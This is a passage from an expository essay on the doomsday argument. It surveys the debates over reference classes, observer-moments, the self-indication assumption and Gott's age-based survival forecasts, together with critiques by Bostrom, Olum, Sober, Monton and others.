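The problem matters most for machines and altered descendants. Leslie hoped to avoid it by looking only a few centuries ahead, because he thought it unlikely that anyone would transfer human thought to machines that people would call human in that time. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about the subject expected machines with human-level thought within the first half of this century.

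When Gott asked "Why am I not an intelligent machine", he assumed that he could have been one. This assumption matters when comparing two possible futures, each with 200 billion humans. In the first, we die out and nothing follows us. In the second, 200 trillion machine minds follow. Our birth rank favours the first future by about 1,000 to 1 if the machine minds are in our reference class, and favours neither if they are not. Bostrom excludes rocks from the class, since nobody could be unsure whether they were a person or a rock, but he leaves superintelligent computers and posthumans as borderline cases.

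### Does sampling moments avoid the problem?

Gott's original argument samples a moment in the life of a thing, and so seems to need no reference class, but the moment must have observers in it. He counted the Berlin Wall as over once it was destroyed or once "there are no visitors left to observe it".

Gott also had to decide what he was observing and when it began. In 1993 he applied the rule both to the human species, then 200,000 years old, and to human spaceflight, then 32 years old. He predicted that spaceflight would last between 10 months and 1,248 years longer. The two forecasts don't conflict, since people can stop flying into space and still survive.

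Farming is roughly 10,000 years old. By Gott's rule, it has a 2.5% chance of lasting more than another 390,000 years, while the species has a 34% chance. These estimates would conflict if farming and the species had to end together, as in the DNA example, because one event would then have two probabilities. Sampling moments therefore moves the problem to the choice of process and starting date. This helps when both are obvious, as with a wall, but humanity's starting date depends on which ancestors we count as human.

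### Observer-moments

Bostrom's own solution, in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, also involves sampling moments, but each is an observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's life. His strong self-sampling assumption is that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments in its reference class. Someone with amnesia who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should therefore be two-thirds sure of being in the first.

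Counting observer-moments differs from counting years, because a crowded year contains more of them than a sparse one, and from counting births, because a long life contains more of them than a short one. When we count births, very long lives can reconcile the doomsday argument with a long future. They could not do so if every observer-moment belonged to one reference class.

But Bostrom argues that observer-moments need not all belong to one reference class. In a new version of Incubator, each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. With a single class, one observer-moment in two knows that it has a black beard if the coin landed tails, and one in four if it landed heads. The probability of tails is then 2/3, as before. If the observer-moment that knows it has a black beard is instead in a class of its own, everything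 in that class has a black beard however the coin landed, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. If people who know that they live early may likewise leave later people out of their class, the doomsday shift disappears.

The case for 2/3 relied on the man working out in the dark what he should believe if his beard turned out to be black, and then adopting that belief when he saw that it was. Bostrom points out that the man also loses information when the lights come on. "This is a moment when I don't know my beard colour" was true and no longer is, so Bayes' theorem does not require him to keep to his earlier calculation.

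That only makes separate classes permissible. Bostrom uses them because a single class of all observers has consequences he finds hard to accept. In one of his thought experiments, Adam and Eve can be almost certain that sex will not lead to pregnancy, because a pregnancy would lead to billions of descendants and make the two of them improbably early.

The reference class can't be too narrow either. Suppose there are two black-bearded observers and one white-bearded observer under one theory, and one black-bearded and two white-bearded under a rival theory. Finding that you have a black beard should favour the first theory by two to one, but if your reference class contains only people with black beards, the finding favours neither. A class this narrow would also prevent cosmologists from using their observations to test theories of a universe so large that every possible observation is made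 by someone by accident.

Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class within these limits will remain partly subjective, like the choice of a prior. The comparison is imperfect because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, and two people could agree on all those beliefs but still choose different reference classes.

In the final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom proposes that anthropic reasoning is rigorous to the extent that it gives the same answer for every reasonable reference class. The doomsday argument does badly on this test because it works only if our reference class includes people in the distant future, who may have very different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps different kinds of brain. He concludes that the argument is "not scientifically rigorous" and that nobody is obliged to accept it. It is stronger against the hypothesis that there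 will be vast numbers of people very like us than against the hypothesis that we will have vast numbers of descendants of any kind, because the first requires a reference class only a little wider than ourselves.

### Whether a large enough class is sufficient

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. In their method, the evidence is that a particular person, Alice, exists with all her memories and that she is the one selected from the class. If Alice has birth rank k, she can exist only if the total number of humans, N, is at least k, and her chance of being selected is then 1/N. This is the same likelihood as in the Carter-Leslie argument.

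They illustrate their view of the class with Alice's birth in Wales, which is slight evidence that the Welsh are a large share of any population she belongs to. Widening the population only adds another factor:

Welsh share of the world = British share of the world × Welsh share of Britain

Alice's evidence supports higher values of all three shares. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is at least as large as the question requires. They say Alice can likewise run one doomsday calculation for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*. Her birth rank is higher in the genus, so the forecast for the genus is more optimistic.

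Their condition would settle the DNA example, since people who know about Crick and Watson are too small a group for a question about all humans. It also conflicts with Bostrom's solution, in which an observer-moment may be the only member of its reference class. They don't tie the class to consciousness, so they see no need to decide whether language models, dogs or ants are conscious before reasoning about life in the universe.

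Enlarging the reference class can weaken the doomsday argument, though. Suppose the human total is again either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with a prior of 5% for the smaller, but the class also includes a quadrillion other observers who exist whatever happens to us. The whole class then has about 1.0 quadrillion members on one hypothesis and 1.2 quadrillion on the other. Alice's selection favours the smaller human total by a factor of only 1.2, so the 5% rises to about 6%, compared with 98% without the extra observers.

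The two classes would give the same answer if the human share of the larger class were independent of the number of humans. But the number of other observers is fixed here, so more humans means a larger human share. Brewer and colleagues accept that such dependence is normal and must be included in the calculation, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

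## Whether the two arguments stand or fall together: the debate since 2002

In Bostrom's example of a million small and a million large civilisations, being human makes our civilisation more likely to be large, which cancels the evidence from our early birth rank. Bostrom accepted this cancellation only if the other civilisations exist. In 2002 the cosmologist Olum argued that the cancellation works just as well if they are merely possible. He concluded that both doomsday arguments fail because each leaves out a factor that favours a long future.

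### Olum's case against both

In the Carter-Leslie argument, the missing factor comes from the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The philosopher Dennis Dieks used this idea against the doomsday argument in 1992, and Bostrom later named it. If N is the total number of humans, SIA multiplies the prior by N. The likelihood of any particular birth rank is 1/N, so for every total at least as large as the rank, the posterior is proportional to

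prior × N × 1/N = prior

With Bostrom's totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, the 5% prior for the smaller total therefore stays at 5%.

In Gott's argument, the missing factor is the one Caves had identified: the longer something lasts, the likelier it is to be under way when someone looks. Among things now in progress, a total duration of T therefore has a probability proportional to the prior times T. Multiplying by Gott's likelihood gives

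prior × T × 1/T = prior

for every duration at least as long as the present age. On either calculation, our position in history rules out the totals we have already passed and tells us nothing more.

The algebra is the same, but the duration factor is much less controversial than SIA when the thing observed is a wall or an atom. Olum gives the example of a radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory. Long-lived nuclei are over-represented among those that still exist, and without the factor of T the calculation gives the wrong decay law. But humans can't observe their own species from outside its lifespan, so we need something like SIA to favour a long human history because we are here to see it. Someone who rejects SIA can therefore accept this objection to Gott's forecast for the Berlin Wall but not to his forecast for humanity.

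Olum's main case for SIA is a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If you use SSA without SIA, your probability for heads rises from 50% to 99%. If you also use SIA, it rises from 1% to 50%.

To decide between these answers, Olum imagines an experimenter who fills the rooms from a large pool of volunteers. If she picks at random, being picked is evidence of tails, and SIA's answer is right. If she has promised you a place whichever way the coin lands, the other answer is right. But if the coin lands tails, at least 990 of the 1,000 people had no such promise, so anyone who reasons as if they had one is treating themselves as special. A critic of SIA can still reject the comparison to a pool of volunteers, because there is no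 pool of people waiting to find out whether they will exist.

Olum also points out an odd jump in the answers SSA gives without SIA. Suppose that tails creates ten billion people. Under SSA alone, the probability of heads before you look at your room number is 50% if heads creates one person, but zero if it creates nobody. With SIA, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people created on heads gets smaller.

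### The presumptuous philosopher

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), Bostrom and Ćirković replied with a thought experiment against SIA. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which they consider equally likely. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, by SIA, the second theory is already a trillion times likelier.

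Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were equally likely beforehand. But he suggests that they may not have been, because the larger a theory's universe, the lower the prior it might deserve. He compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. If you would still refuse when the stranger promises ten million, your confidence in the promise must fall at least as fast as the payment grows.

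Bostrom and Ćirković answer that scientists prefer theories with fewer assumptions, not theories with less matter, and that cosmologists readily accept enormous universes. They also change the example so that both theories propose a universe of the same size, but one contains a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the crowded universe and loses when an experiment favours the other theory. Although the experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, the philosopher still gives the winning theory a probability of one in a million and bets again. A prior that penalised theories for having more observers would prevent this, but it would also cancel the effect of SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

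Rejecting SIA doesn't prevent such extreme confidence. *The unpresumptuous philosopher*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and argues that the two sides are equally presumptuous. If the physicists learned that they were among the first trillion trillion observers, then under SSA without SIA they would have to become a trillion times as confident of the smaller universe, again without an experiment. This is a good reply to Leslie, but a weaker one to Bostrom and Ćirković, who reject the Carter-Leslie argument as well as SIA. They rely on Bostrom's view that the reference class can change with what an observer knows. They set Gott's version aside in a footnote.

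Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agrees that the philosopher is unreasonable but denies that SIA is to blame. The shift towards fewer observers can be based on any property that the same number of people would have under both hypotheses, so it doesn't require knowing one's birth rank. Monton's example is being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute of 9 April 2002. The philosopher has properties like this too, so both shifts apply and the theories stay equally likely.

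Bradley (2005) argues in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* that Monton's construction fails. The *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, an annotated list of papers, contains the objection that everyone comes from some planet or region, so if this were a reason to favour the smaller universe, every observer would have that reason, whatever their evidence. Monton could reply that SIA also gives every observer a reason to favour the larger universe, whatever their evidence.

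### Replies on Gott's behalf

Monton and Kierland give three replies to the argument that the duration factor cancels Gott's likelihood:

- Gott's prior may already describe things that exist now, in which case it includes the factor of T.
- Caves and Olum assume that things of the relevant kind begin at random times. If we knew that all of them exist now, for example, the factor of T would disappear.
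- We may be likelier to come across a thing at some stages of its life than at others. The likelihood would then not be 1/T, and the two factors would not cancel exactly.

The reply about the prior supports Gott's particular figures, while the last two replies show only that present age can still carry information. A prior of 1/T for things in progress is the same as a prior of 1/T² for all things of that kind, which is the prior Caves said Gott needed. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but differ over whether someone ignorant of the scale should apply the 1/T prior to everything that ever exists or only to what exists now. Monton and Kierland prefer the latter but admit that rationality doesn't require it.

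Gott gave his own defence in 2007, using Jeffreys's problem of the numbered trams. A tram in your home town differs from one in a town you happen to visit, because most people live in larger towns than average. Caves would therefore multiply the prior by n, the number of trams. Gott supposes that the numbers of trams in different towns follow an exponential distribution, λe^(−λn), but that we don't know the rate λ. For a given λ, home towns follow the distribution λ²ne^(−λn). Averaging this over a prior of 1/λ gives

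∫ λ²ne^(−λn) × (1/λ) dλ = 1/n

The scale-invariant prior therefore survives the weighting, and multiplying by the likelihood of 1/n gives Gott's rule.

This calculation favours large towns for each value of λ, but it doesn't favour the values of λ that make towns larger. If we also weight λ by the average town size, 1/λ, the integral gives a constant instead of 1/n. Multiplying by the likelihood then gives back the original 1/n prior, as Caves and Olum would expect, and there is no finite 95% limit.

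For intelligent species, Gott's defence requires that our existence not favour theories on which such species generally last longer. The Carter-Leslie argument also requires that we not favour a hypothesis merely because it implies more observers, so on this point the two arguments stand or fall together. Gott adds that an estimate based on humanity's characteristics already includes the weighting for more observers, because humanity is the only intelligent species we know. If he is right, we cannot apply that weighting again to cancel the Carter-Leslie shift. Monton and Kierland mention SIA at the end of their paper but leave open how it affects humanity's prospects.

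### Sober's tests

Sober rejects both arguments without using SIA. He thinks an urn is a good model only where a chance process is at work. Leslie had compared us to someone hit by an arrow on a small island, who wonders whether it was aimed. Sober replies that an archer has a tendency either to aim or to shoot at random, but nothing has a tendency to assign people places in human history. Bostrom's dungeon is a counterexample to Sober's view for anyone who accepts Bostrom's answer to it.

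Sober also argues that the two sampling assumptions are claims about the world and that the evidence is against both. He proposes a separate test for each. The assumptions conflict unless births are spread evenly over time, and human births have not been, so at most one could be true of us.

The test of Gott's argument is whether older species have longer futures. Sober thinks the sampling assumption implies that they do, and contrasts this with Van Valen's evidence that a species' risk of extinction doesn't depend on its age. He imagines bears that must evolve longer fur as the climate cools. Their prospects improve over time if they evolve faster than the climate changes, and get worse if they evolve more slowly. Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis is that most species just keep pace with changes in their environment.

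The link between a species' age and how much longer it is likely to last comes from Gott's prior, not from the assumption that we observe the species at a random moment. If the risk of extinction is constant and people observe species at random moments, the future still exceeds the past half the time. Van Valen's evidence is therefore a reason not to use the 1/T prior for species, but it is not evidence against the sampling assumption.

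Sober tests Leslie's assumption on organisations, because each of us belongs to only one species. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, and later an orchestra, a sailing club and the American Philosophical Association. He argues that if all four began at the same time and still exist, Leslie's assumption implies that the ones he joined earlier should tend to end sooner. He sees no such tendency, and thinks there would be one only if joining an organisation set off something like a time bomb.

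This test is unfair because Leslie's assumption doesn't imply the correlation. Suppose an organisation is 50 years old and will last either 100 years or 1,000. If the year in which someone joined is a random year of its existence, the chance that it was year 5 is 1/100 for the shorter life and 1/1,000 for the longer. The chances are the same for year 45. Both dates favour the shorter life by 10 to 1, so the date of joining makes no difference. The correlation appears only when we include organisations that have already ended, which Sober deliberately leaves out. Organisations also differ from humanity in that their members existed beforehand and decided to join.

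Sober expects that most biologists would tell anyone without data to "go out and get some". Monton and Kierland think we may still form expectations in the meantime. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another that has been erupting for ten years. It would be much more surprising if the older one stopped just then. Sober could reply that, for all the visitor knows, most geysers stop at about ten years. Monton and Kierland answer that this is only one possibility among many, and that on most of the others the older geyser will last longer. The example supports a general link between past and future duration, but not Gott's exact odds.

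### What Gott's record can show

Sober considers Gott's own tests too weak. Checking whether something ended within a 95% interval is like testing whether a coin is fair by seeing whether 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. Gott's reasoning also implies much more specific probabilities, such as that the Soviet Union, when it was about 50 years old, had a 20% chance of lasting between 33 and 75 more years and a 2.5% chance of lasting more than another 1,950. Sober doubts that one in forty repressive regimes of that age lasts that long.

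A referee of Sober's paper supplied a more detailed test. Of Gott's 44 New York shows, 38 had closed by the start of 2002. The referee divided each of these runs into twentieths and counted how often Gott's date fell in each. If the dates were random, about two would fall in each twentieth. The actual counts ranged from zero to four, with three in the first twentieth and none in the last. The counts for the four quarters of a run were 9, 11, 7 and 11, close to the 9.5 expected for each. Gott's success rate with the world leaders, 94.6% of the decided cases, is also consistent with random dates.

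These results support the sampling assumption for shows and leaders, but an overall success rate can't test the prior. That requires looking at things of a particular age, as Olum did with the Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days, the probability of a run of length T falls roughly as 1/T^1.7. This is close to the 1/T² that makes Gott's rule correct at each age, which helps to explain its success with long-running shows. The rule does worse with new shows: it gives one that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, while the figure from Olum's data is 78%.

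A single success is even weaker evidence. In 1996 Gott gave the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, a 95% chance that their next win would come between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and Gott counts this as a success. Caves points out that under Gott's rule they had only a 10% chance of winning by then. If all 30 clubs were equally likely to win each year, the chance would have been 26%.

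A comparable test for humanity would need many intelligent species, each observed at a random moment by one of its own members, and a record of when each died out. We know of only one such species, and it still exists. Data about other things don't tell us which prior is right for species like ours. Gott cites a study of 2,256 world leaders, which found that time already in power was the best predictor of how much longer they would stay. That is good evidence about leaders, but getting it required data on leaders.

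### Keeping part of Gott's argument

Monton has been on both sides of the debate over Gott. In 2001 Monton and Roush argued that Gott had no justification for assuming that humanity won't last for ever, and that his argument refutes itself. In January 2005 Monton wrote in a note added to the paper's online entry that he now thought the argument "mostly right". In 2006 he and Kierland defended a narrower claim than Gott's original one, that in many circumstances, the older something is, the longer it is likely to last.

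Monton and Kierland apply this reasoning even where Gott's figures would be wrong, and call the resulting change in expectations a Gott-like shift. For example, a couple who have been married for years will probably stay together longer than a couple who married a few weeks ago, although we know far too much about marriage to use the 1/T prior.

They also clarify when a moment counts as random. Suppose a park ranger takes you to see a geyser during the one phase in which it shoots purple liquid. The moment is special, but you can still use the geyser's age because you don't know whether that phase tends to come early or late. Gott's wedding guest can't use the marriage's age in the same way, because the guest knows that the wedding comes early in the marriage.

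Monton can therefore reject the Carter-Leslie argument because of SIA and still use age to predict how long geysers will last. It is harder to do both when predicting how long humanity will last, because with a steady population, a history that lasts twice as long has twice as many people, so SIA would cancel Gott's likelihood too. Gott's figures would hold only if the prior were 1/T after that weighting.

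Pisaturo (2009), in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, also separates the two arguments. Pisaturo calls the doomsday argument fallacious because it confuses future longevity with total longevity. An estimate of the dangers ahead concerns the future, whereas the formula needs a prior for the total. A future figure is easily converted into a total by adding past births, so 140 billion future births and 60 billion past ones make 200 billion. The objection is more serious if the estimate already takes our place in history into account, because the doomsday argument would then count the same evidence twice. Leslie has to say that the estimate doesn't take it into account, which is the gap Bostrom found in Leslie's version.

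Pisaturo finds Gott's own reasoning flawed and contradictory, but accepts one of his conclusions as plausible and equivalent to Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace's rule applies to something that has a constant but unknown chance of surviving each period. If every value of that chance was equally probable beforehand, something that has survived n periods survives m more with probability

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

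When n is large and m is Y times n, this is very close to Gott's 1/(1 + Y). The result doesn't depend on a random observer, so someone can reject SSA and keep the formula. But it assumes a constant risk. As Olum notes, how long we survived before we could destroy ourselves is little evidence of how long we will survive now that we can. Pisaturo also proposes an objective standard for choosing whether to count years, people or something else.

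Benétreau-Dupin thinks Gott's argument needs a different remedy from Leslie's. Rejecting the assumption that we are typical removes Leslie's reason for expecting an earlier end. But Gott's prior would still yield a prediction even if we assumed we live in, say, the first tenth of humanity. Benétreau-Dupin therefore traces the problem to the prior, which turns ignorance into a definite forecast, and proposes representing ignorance by a set of priors and accepting only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

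The set contains every prior proportional to 1/N^γ with γ greater than 1. Benétreau-Dupin argues that the 95% upper limit on N grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the set yields no prediction. But with a likelihood of 1/N, the limit is the birth rank multiplied by 20^(1/γ), which approaches 20 times the rank, Gott's limit, as γ approaches 1. Under every prior in the set, therefore, the probability that the total is at most 20 times the rank is at least 95%.

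The proposal works if the set also includes priors that are nearly flat up to some very large total. With a flat prior that stops at 1,000 times the rank, the chance of exceeding Gott's limit is 57%. With a cut-off at a million times the rank, the chance is 78%, and it approaches 100% as the cut-off increases. No limit then holds for every prior, so Gott's forecast disappears, but the Carter-Leslie shift remains because a likelihood of 1/N still moves each of these priors towards smaller totals.
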